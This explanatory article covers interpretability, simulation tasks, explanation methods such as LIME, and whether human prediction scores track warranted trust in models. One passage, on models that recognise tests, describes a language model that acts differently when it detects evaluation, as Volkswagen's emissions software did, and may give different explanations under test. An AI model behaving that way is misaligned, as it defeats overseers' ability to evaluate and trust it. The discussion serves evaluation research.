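# Interpretability measured by human task performance, and whether it tracks trust in a model

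## What do interpretability, human task performance and trust mean?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand what a model does and why. A model is a program that learns from data how to turn an input into an output, such as an apartment's size and location into a price, or a question into a written answer. The largest models compute each output from billions of numbers, and no one can find the reason for an answer by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore produce explanations, meaning anything shown to a person to make a model's behaviour understandable. Many researchers judge an explanation by how well people do at a task once they have it, often predicting the model's output. Much of the interest in these scores comes from the hope that people who can reason about a model will know when to trust it and when not to.

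Interpretability has never had a settled meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the term stood for several ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it broadly as the ability to present a system to a human in understandable terms, which leaves experiments to show what people in fact understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, treated it as a hidden property that nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can only vary things that may influence it, such as the number of features a model uses, and measure what people can then do.

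### Kinds of explanation

Sometimes the explanation is the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear regression to price apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area or the number of bathrooms, by a fixed number called a coefficient and added up the results. Some participants could see the coefficients and others could not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation could account for differences in what they did.

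Under Lipton's strict definition, a model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this by hand for a linear model with few enough coefficients, but Lipton pointed out that a linear model with thousands of features fails the standard. A compact neural network might come closer. "Simulatability" now usually has a looser meaning, which is how well a person can predict a model's output by any method.

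For models too large to inspect directly, feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the original model f near the chosen input, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

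In their illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu. But the scores only approximate the model's behavior, and only for cases close to that patient's. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the same family of methods for current language models and calls them highlight explanations. Sun also notes that scoring each word separately cannot show that a prediction depended on two words together.

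Explanations can also be similar examples. A model might classify a tumour as malignant and show the most similar earlier tumours. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a similar model for film reviews. It learns prototypes for positive and negative reviews, gives a new review the class of its nearest prototype, and shows that prototype to the user.

Language models can also write their own explanations. A self-explanation is a model's written account of why it gave an answer, while reasoning text is the step-by-step text it writes before the answer. Both are far easier to read than a column of coefficients, but that doesn't guarantee they are accurate. Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: plausibility (it makes sense to a reader), utility (it helps the reader reach some goal) and faithfulness (it reflects the computation that produced the output).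 Lipton had already warned in 2016 that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with misleading but plausible ones.

Human task performance appears to measure utility. It is less clear how much it reveals about faithfulness, although *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) presents simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which people or language-model judges predict the model's behavior.

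### Kinds of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it an important baseline how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them simpler tasks, so researchers can recruit lay participants instead of scarce specialists and control factors such as time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score a formal property, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate when experiments with people had already shown that models with that property, or of that kind, are interpretable.

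Two further terms cut across this scheme. In a decision task, a person helped by a model must reach the right answer about the world, such as the correct diagnosis or the actual sale price. A proxy task is an artificial task, usually simulation, that researchers use in place of the work the model is meant to support. (Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves kept the word "proxy" for evaluation without people.)

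Few papers on explainable AI report studies with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject from a decade of literature and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Their keyword search will have missed papers that tested people without mentioning it in the title or abstract, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%.

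Language models have since begun to replace the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes recent work in which a language model reads the explanation and makes the prediction, because studies with people are hard to scale up. This approach doesn't fit neatly into any of the 2017 categories, because it uses a human-grounded task without humans. According to the paper's subtitle, such simulators can bypass the explanations.

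In forward simulation, one of the two main forms of simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a given input. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's estimate of an apartment's price, showed them that estimate, and then asked for their own. Each trial therefore contained both a proxy task and a decision task. Simulation accuracy is the share of the model's outputs that a person predicts correctly, including outputs that are wrong.

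Counterfactual simulation asks people about altered inputs. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and has to say what must change to get a desired output, such as what would have to be different in a loan application for the model to approve it. Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting people's edits. This is now the usual version, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare feature attributions put into words with the reasons that language models write themselves.

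The step from one case to others matters especially for self-explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally describes how a reader forms a mental model from one input, output and explanation, then uses it to infer the output on a new input or concludes that the output can't be inferred. Suppose a language model answers that a dolphin is not a fish, with the explanation that animals that breathe air are not fish. A reader will expect it to give the same answer for a lungfish. If it classifies the lungfish as a fish, the explanation misled the reader even though it sounded plausible.

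### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* uses Lee and See's standard definition of trust, which is roughly the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A person can easily do one without the other.

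A model is trustworthy if it does what people are trusting it to do, such as pricing apartments accurately or treating applicants of different races alike. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust and trustworthiness "entirely disentangled", since people can trust a bad model and distrust a good one. They call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it and it would change if the trustworthiness did.

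Researchers mostly measure the attitude of trust by asking people about it, usually on a questionnaire scale. This stated trust is different from reliance, which is how far people act on the model's output. The two are related, but not closely enough for one to replace the other. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge eight fact-checking verdicts each, choosing either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. Stated trust correlated with use of the verdicts at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so relying on the system may have shaped their stated trust as much as trust shaped their reliance. The link was weaker in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists.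 Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were better at switching to its correct advice and worse at resisting its incorrect advice.

More reliance is therefore not always better. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong; over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gave this as a common definition of appropriate reliance but noted that the literature had not clearly defined the term. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that the measures were still fragmented.

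An average score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people got better at following correct advice or at overriding incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overrode incorrect advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. Overall appropriate reliance rose, but there was no sign that people had become better at catching the model's mistakes.

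### Two readers

An invented example shows how much a reader's skill at predicting a model can differ from the quality of their judgement. A model answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 80 right. For each question, two readers separately predict the model's output, see it, and then give their own final answer.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs predicted correctly | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
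| Right outputs accepted | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Final answers that are right | 80 | 90 |

Reader A's simulation accuracy is 25 points higher than Reader B's, but A accepts every answer and so repeats all 20 of the model's mistakes. Reader B rejects 5 right answers and accepts 5 wrong ones, making 10 errors in total, half as many as A or the model working alone.

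Reader A mispredicted only 5 outputs in all, so A must have correctly predicted at least 15 of the 20 wrong ones, but did not know they were wrong.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person can understand: the task (what the right answer is), the model's outputs (what it will say) and the model's errors (where it is wrong). Reader A understands the outputs. Reader B is much better at recognising the errors, which is equivalent to knowing the truth when there are only two possible answers, since anyone who sees the model say "true" and recognises a mistake knows that the answer is "false". B's ability to recognise errors most likely comes from knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation drawn from the model can teach people about its outputs, but cannot improve their understanding of its errors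 unless they bring some relevant intuition.

### The chain of claims

Anyone who takes good human performance as a reason to trust a model is relying on several claims at once, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold:

1. The explanation improves people's performance at a task, compared with seeing the model without it.
2. They perform better because they understand the model, and not because they know the subject or have found a shortcut through the test.
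3. People who understand the model better trust it more, or at least differently, in what they say or in what they do.
4. The trust is deserved: people give it to models that do what they are trusted to do, and withhold it from models that do not.

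## Must a person be able to reason about a model before trusting it?

Those four claims matter most if trust has to rest on understanding. If a long record of good results could justify trust on its own, people would not need to reason about a model to trust it, and how well they predicted its output would hardly matter.

### The argument from human reasoning

Lipton in 2016 and Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017 each supplied part of the argument for requiring understanding. Its strictest version comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Put together, it runs like this:

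1. People want things from a model, such as safety and fairness, that its developers cannot fully measure or write into its objective.
2. Tests cannot make up for this, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which the model might fail.
3. A person who can follow the model's reasoning can check whether it is sound, even for situations that nobody tested.
4. So where mistakes are costly, a person must be able to follow a model's reasoning before trusting it.

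Lipton traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what developers train a model to do and the consequences of its mistakes in use. An employer may want a hiring model to find productive people lawfully and ethically, but training optimizes only for what someone has quantified. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this gap incompleteness and distinguished it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in their estimate of a missile's position, but not the effect of a factor they never thought to include. Similarly, no one can list every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory.

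Lipton's best example is a 2015 model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that kept those patients alive. The model would have passed a test on cases from the same hospitals, since they contained the same pattern, but a doctor who saw the rule would have objected.

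Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote of the methods that approximate an opaque model with a simpler one. If the simpler model always matched the original, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in one case out of ten, and people don't know which.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see immediately that these rules ignore how serious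 the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black-box models when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

None of these writers argues that understanding a model should raise trust in it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models permit "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and that the decision may well be to distrust. They also exempt some uses from the need for interpretability, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where people can check and correct the output afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

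The exemption for collision avoidance implies that people can trust some models without being able to reason about them. Mistakes there can kill people, so the reason for trusting the system has to be that engineers have studied it well and validated it in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as only one way of making the gaps in a problem's formulation visible, which is a weaker claim than saying that explanations are required.

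Another weakness in the argument is that a person who reads the model's reasoning will not necessarily catch what tests leave out. To catch it, the reader has to see the real reasoning, follow it, and recognise what is wrong with it. The error in the asthma rule was easy to recognise because every doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rudin's demand for the exact reasoning may also be too strict. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can improve clinicians' working understanding of a black box and make the clinician and the AI more accurate together.

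### Trust in a contract, and where it comes from

Jacovi and colleagues' account allows a person to trust a model without understanding it. They hold that people always trust a model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract may be that the model gives correct answers, protects private data or treats racial groups alike, and a model can meet one contract while violating another. They also hold that trust requires risk, so someone who would lose nothing if the model failed is not trusting it.

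Even when the contract is "the model is correct", people need, on this account, a way to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Suppose a credit model is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin flip. An explanation then shows that it is much more reliable for some groups of applicants than for others. Its accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer now knows when to rely on it.

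Warranted trust can have two sources. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the model really reaches its decisions and this matches the user's own idea of good reasoning. Understanding alone is not enough, because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for some expert task and still not know whether the branches make sense. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be test results, performance in use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model.

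Jacovi and colleagues point out that extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. The test cases have to resemble the ones the model will be used on, the recorded answers have to be right, the world must not have changed much since the cases were collected, and the measure has to capture the contract. The last condition is hard to meet for fairness, for example, because fairness has several formal measures and no model can satisfy them all.

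They also suggest testing whether people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. If the trust doesn't change, something other than the model's quality was causing it, perhaps a polished interface. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel of experts took up the same distinction and agreed that medicine should promote only warranted trust.

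### The case for running the model instead

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that trust does not require interpretability. He points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand and gradually come to trust the device.

He then sorts the ways of knowing a model into a ladder:

| Level | What the person can do | What they can find out |
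|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Use it in a limited way | What kinds of input and output it has |
| 2 | Run it at will, without seeing inside | How it performs on any task and any data |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand its workings | What it has learned and how it decides |

Shen defines trustworthiness as a probability:

P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

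Here f is the model, D is the range of cases it will face, T is the set of things to measure, and S equals 1 if the results meet the contract. B is all the evidence so far. For an X-ray model, D might be next year's patients at one hospital, T might be the share of pneumonias found and the number of false alarms, and S might equal 1 if both meet minimum standards. The more likely the model is to meet those standards, given the evidence, the more trustworthy it is.

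Shen calls each item in B a behaviour certificate, which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. For example, if a classifier gets a photograph right but fails when someone rotates it, the classifier will probably fail on other rotated photographs. Understanding a model can also supply certificates. Researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of spoons, so it will probably miss sauce without a spoon.

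Shen's position is hard to dismiss because what people learn from looking inside a model bears on trust only by helping them predict what the model will do, and they can check such predictions directly by running it. So Shen concludes that level 2 is enough. Level 3 alone often isn't enough, because nobody can foresee everything a complicated program will do by reading its code. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users of a program to beware of bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

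Shen's title calls running the model "necessary and sufficient", but in the text he allows that a person can judge a simple model against a simple contract just by reading it. For example, anyone who reads Rudin's three rules can see that they never use income. But finding out how often the people they flag are later arrested requires records of what happened. Shen also admits that testing a model properly can take enormous effort.

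Medicine offers the best precedent for his view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If trials are a better guide than theories, doctors put patients at risk when they choose a less accurate model because its reasoning is easier to follow.

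Some critics call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer interpretable medical AI to more accurate black boxes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may have this preference, and that this gives designers reason enough to care about interpretability. That is a fair point about which tools doctors will adopt, but it does not show that doctors would be right to prefer the interpretable ones.

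Whether choosing a transparent model means giving up accuracy depends on the data. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is any general trade-off. Their case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of past strokes, where simple models do about as well as complicated ones. Shen answers that in many important applications no transparent model has matched the best opaque ones. No transparent model matches today's language models, so Rudin's proposed law would not forbid them.

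Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add a philosophical objection to explaining one model with another. The reader has to believe that the simpler model represents the original correctly, and an attractive heat map is no reason to believe it. The explanation therefore only moves the opacity from the first model to the second. This objection counts against methods such as LIME, but not against Rudin's three rules, because in that case people read the model itself.

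Durán and Jongsma think a model's reliability can justify believing its results. They do not think it is enough to justify acting on them, because a doctor who accepts a diagnosis still has to work out what would be good for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons to worry.

The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard, because aspirin and lithium have decades of use behind them and a new drug has to go through clinical trials. Rudin and colleagues object that fertility clinics select embryos with black-box models that have never been tested in a randomised trial. They also describe one such model whose published score was inflated because the test included many obvious cases.

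### How much can testing show?

Simple arithmetic shows what a clean test record is worth. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

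A tester who has seen no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same one-in-a-million claim then takes about 4.7 million trials.

A test with three million trials may be easy or impossible, because a computer can run the model that many times but someone has to know the right answer each time. A hospital that reads 100 scans a day would need 82 years to collect three million. One failure in a million is also not always a strict standard, since a model that answers a billion questions a day could still fail a thousand times daily.

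The bound also holds only for the mix of cases that the tester sampled. Suppose the model always fails on one type of case, which makes up a millionth of the test data. Three million trials will include three such cases on average, but about one time in twenty they will include none. If that type makes up 1% of cases in real use, the model will fail 1% of the time, ten thousand times the bound.

Rudin gives the example of a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. A cue like that can work well throughout a test and then fail when the hospital buys new equipment. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem.

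Shen draws another lesson from early medical models that developers trained at one hospital and wrongly expected to work at another. In his view, the tests showed only that the models worked at the first hospital. Testing at a second hospital would have revealed the failure, but a person who had noticed that a model relied on the word "portable" could have predicted it earlier and would have known how to fix it.

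Knowing how a model works can also replace many trials. Suppose developers build a loan model so that a higher income can never lower an applicant's score. If it approves someone who earns £30,000, it will approve the same application at every higher income, so nobody needs to test those cases. Rudin counts this kind of constraint as a mild form of interpretability. Shen counts it as design information, which a person can use without looking inside the finished model. Part of their disagreement is only about what to call such knowledge.

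One advantage of testing over inspection is that a clean record gives an estimate of the model's failure rate, however rough, and each further trial improves the estimate. A person who reads a model's reasoning and finds nothing wrong cannot attach a failure rate to that judgement unless someone has measured how often such readers miss problems.

### Agents, and models that recognise tests

Shen treats a model as a fixed function without memory, so the same input always produces the same output. If the model makes random choices, he counts the random numbers as part of the input. This assumption allows past tests to count as evidence about how the model will behave later, and it is nearly true for a model that prices apartments.

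It is much less useful for an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as fixing a software bug. An agent is still a function if its input includes everything it has read, done and stored so far, but then it almost never receives the same input twice. Its actions also affect its later inputs, so nobody can collect a fair sample of those inputs in advance. Shen acknowledges the general problem when he says that a model moves closer to being non-deterministic, from the user's point of view, if its input is random and beyond the user's control.

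Small error rates also add up. If an agent takes 10,000 steps to finish a task, and each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 1% of its tasks will contain an error. In practice one mistake often leads to another, so it is safer to treat the whole task as a single trial. Testing the one-in-a-million claim then takes three million complete tasks. Retraining the model or changing its tools creates a different function, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

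A model that can tell a test from real use creates a worse problem, even if it is fixed and has no memory. Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, are the classic example from outside AI. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during them, so repeating the test would have produced the same good result every time. A language model could do something similar if test questions differed from real ones in any way it could detect. Three million clean trials would then limit the failure rate only on inputs that look like tests, and the rate on other inputs could be anything.

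Testers can respond by using inputs from real use, which Jacovi and colleagues consider the most representative evidence, but they can get these only after people have started to depend on the model. Otherwise, testers have to make their tests indistinguishable from real use or look inside the model for whatever it uses to tell the two apart.

Asking a model to explain itself does not count as examining its internal workings, because the explanation is another output. A model that behaves differently during a test may also give different explanations then. On Shen's ladder, an explanation produced by running the model reaches level 3 only if it accurately describes the model's workings.

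### What does looking inside add?

Shen grants that interpretability has some real benefits where testing is weakest. He argues that a person's ability to simulate a model matters, even though a computer can do it faster and more precisely, because people know other things about the world. Someone who understands a model can think of a realistic case that would break it, before anyone has collected data on such cases.

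Understanding a model also helps when people cannot yet say exactly what they want. They may recognise that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates. This is very close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant by incompleteness. Shen would rather have developers define the contract first and then build a model to meet it, but they can only include requirements they have thought of. They are more likely to think of "must not depend on the type of X-ray machine" after seeing a model that does depend on it, and they can then test for it.

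Shen also notes that inspecting a model's reasoning is better at justifying distrust than trust. A single serious flaw is enough to show that the model cannot be trusted with certain cases, but dozens of sensible-looking reasons do not show that it will perform well.

However, Shen lists three drawbacks. People who rely on an explanation have to decide whether to trust both the explanation and the model. A transparent model may be less accurate than an opaque one. And an explanation can make people trust a model more than it deserves, although *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) notes that explanations can also lower clinicians' trust or leave it unchanged.

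One person can examine a model and another can rely on it. Shen compares developers to lawyers, who select and present evidence, and users to a jury. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts check AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems on that basis. They want this to replace after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, but their criticism does not extend to models that are interpretable by design. In a 2025 review, Blackman found the arguments against black boxes in medicine compelling for systems that act autonomously, but not for every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

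A person can justifiably trust a model they can't reason about if its task is narrow and its test cases closely resemble real ones. Examining how the model works becomes more important the less its tests resemble real use and the harder it is to define failure in advance.

### Where prediction scores fit in

Jacovi and colleagues think simulatability can show something more limited than the understanding this argument demands. On their account, people trust a model in order to anticipate what it will do. A loan officer who trusts a credit model, for example, expects it to behave as its contract specifies and plans accordingly. Simulation accuracy can therefore indicate whether trust has achieved its purpose.

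But that reading assumes that people already trust the model. A participant who guesses a credit model's outputs in an experiment has no loan at stake and so, by their definition, is not trusting the model. An applicant who is certain that the model is biased against young people may predict its rejections perfectly and still not want to rely on it.

A good score also does not show that any trust is warranted. People may predict well because of something unrelated to the model's quality, such as a helpful interface, that will be missing elsewhere. Tests that cover one output at a time also cannot show whether a model protects privacy or whether its decisions are skewed across thousands of cases. Jacovi and colleagues consider simulatability useful but call it dangerous to rely on alone.

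A doctor using the pneumonia model could have ended up like Reader A in the earlier example. If she had learned the asthma rule and applied it, she would have predicted the model's scores very well and sent the asthma patients to the back of the queue.

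## How is human performance turned into a score for interpretability or trust?

Simulation accuracy would not have revealed that doctor's mistake. Other scores also measure how fast people answer, whether they change their minds after seeing the model's output, and whether the change helped.

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) made the most direct attempt to connect interpretability to trust. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, they defined a score for how well an explanation works and derived a trust score from it.

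### From an interpretability score to a trust score

Schmidt and Biessmann start from three propositions:

1. The quality of an explanation method should not depend on the task or the model.
2. It should capture intuitive understanding.
3. Faster and more accurate decisions are a sign of intuitive understanding.

They therefore combine speed and agreement with the model into one number, the information transfer rate:

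ITR = I(H; M) / t

H stands for the labels that people give, M for the model's labels, and t for the mean response time in seconds. I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of labels reveals about the other:

I(H; M) = Σ p(h, m) log₂ [p(h, m) / (p(h) p(m))]

For a two-way choice, I is 0 if people agree with the model only as often as expected by chance, and 1 bit if they always agree and the two labels are equally common.

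The trust coefficient divides this rate by the same rate for the true labels, Y:

T = ITR(H; M) / ITR(H; Y)

People who repeat the model's mistakes match its answers more closely than the correct ones. Schmidt and Biessmann therefore interpret a T above 1 as too much trust, and a T below 1 as a sign that people rely on their own judgement.

They tried both scores on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers sorted books into nine categories and 1,024 IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. The model, a logistic regression that used only which words a text contained, was about 87% accurate on both tasks. Nine workers labelled each text. Each was randomly shown plain text, three words selected by LIME, or three words selected by COVAR, a simpler method that selects words whose presence correlates with the model's predictions across many texts.

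| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: correct labels | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| IMDb: mean time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| IMDb: ITR with the model's labels (bit/s) | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| IMDb: ITR with the true labels (bit/s) | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| IMDb: T | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |
| Books: ITR with the model's labels (bit/s) | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Books: T | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |

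Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that COVAR's explanations were the more interpretable, and that they led workers to trust the model too much on the film reviews.

The interpretability score depends heavily on the task, although the first proposition asks for one that doesn't. COVAR raised the score by 260% on the film reviews but by only 21% on the books. Schmidt and Biessmann recommend comparing explanation methods only on the same task and model, which is sensible but much weaker than the proposition. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a worker who always gave the opposite of the model's label would get a perfect 1 bit with a simulation accuracy of zero.

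More importantly, the workers had to give the correct label, not predict the model's output. Anyone good at labeling will usually agree with a model that is right 87% of the time, so the score mixes understanding of the model with skill at the task.

### What does the trust coefficient measure?

Schmidt and Biessmann say that T captures how long people take as well as which labels they choose. But both rates describe the same answers. If both use the same mean time, it cancels:

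T = I(H; M) / I(H; Y)

The published numbers fit this reading. With 78% of labels right and 8.91 seconds per review, the rate for the true labels should be about 0.027 bit/s, and the published rate is 0.028. So two workers who give the same labels get the same T, even if one deliberates and the other rushes.

T also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose that a task has two equally common classes and that the model's errors are symmetric. If a person's labels match another set of labels with probability a, the mutual information is

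I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

An annotator who is always right matches an 87% accurate model 87% of the time. That gives 0.44 bits with the model and 1 bit with the truth, so T is 0.44. For an annotator who always copies the model, the two values are reversed and T is 2.26.

| Model accuracy | T for a perfect annotator | T for a pure copier |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 87% | 0.44 | 2.26 |
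| 95% | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.09 |

COVAR's trust coefficient of 1.215 is well below the score for blindly copying an 87% accurate model, but above the score for blindly copying a 99% accurate one. Comparing the trust coefficients of two models therefore requires correcting for the models' accuracy.

The dividing line at 1 does have a fixed meaning. In a balanced two-class task, people who do better than chance score above 1 exactly when they repeat more than half of the model's mistakes, because agreeing with the model makes them right when it is right and wrong when it is wrong.

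Under the same assumptions, a rough calculation from the IMDb results suggests that workers repeated about a third of the model's mistakes without highlights and somewhat more than 60% with COVAR. This is decent evidence that the highlights pulled people towards wrong labels. The workers without highlights saw nothing from the model, so they presumably made the same mistakes because some reviews, such as sarcastic ones, mislead both people and word-counting models.

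It is hard to call any of this trust, because people can't trust a model, or choose to rely on it, if they don't know it exists. Schmidt and Biessmann write that the model was "invisible to the workers", who saw at most some highlighted words. With plain text, T measures how much people's mistakes happen to coincide with the model's. With highlights, it also includes the influence of the highlighted words, which workers may have taken for help from whoever set the task. The change in T between plain text and highlights is more informative than its level, since it at least removes the mistakes that people would have shared with the model anyway.

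The control with random highlights is inconclusive. It gave the lowest T for books, 0.673, but in a separate experiment. Schmidt and Biessmann report that random highlights lowered the interpretability score by 4.5%. If that is relative to the 0.156 in the main experiment, the rate for the true labels must have been about 0.22 bit/s, higher than with COVAR. Random highlights are very unlikely to have made people better at sorting books than real ones did, so the two experiments are probably not comparable.

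### Weight of advice

Researchers can separate influence from coincidence by asking for an answer before people see the model's. Psychologists have long done this with human advisers. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and estimates again, and the weight of advice is the share of the distance that they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

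*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that a flight covers 400 km, receives the advice 500 km, and settles on 450 km. They moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, the mean weight is typically about 0.3, so people favour their own estimate.

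People who behave very differently can have the same mean. A person who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice has a mean of 0.3, and so does one who adopts it completely in three of ten trials and ignores it in the rest.

The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Many researchers use absolute differences, so a person who moves away from the advice, from 400 km to 350 km, also gets a weight of 0.5. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded the 3% of answers outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. The sleep researchers instead set every weight above 1 to 1.

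Above all, the weight of advice does not depend on the true answer. Moving an estimate from 400 to 450 km, a weight of 0.5 in this example, cuts the error from 30 km to 20 if the real distance is 430 km, but raises it from 10 km to 40 if the real distance is 410 km.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

When the answer is yes or no, a person can't move partway toward the model's answer, so each weight is either 0 or 1. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the average weight over all disagreements the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the model's answer. A high switch fraction is good if the model was right in those cases and bad if it was wrong.

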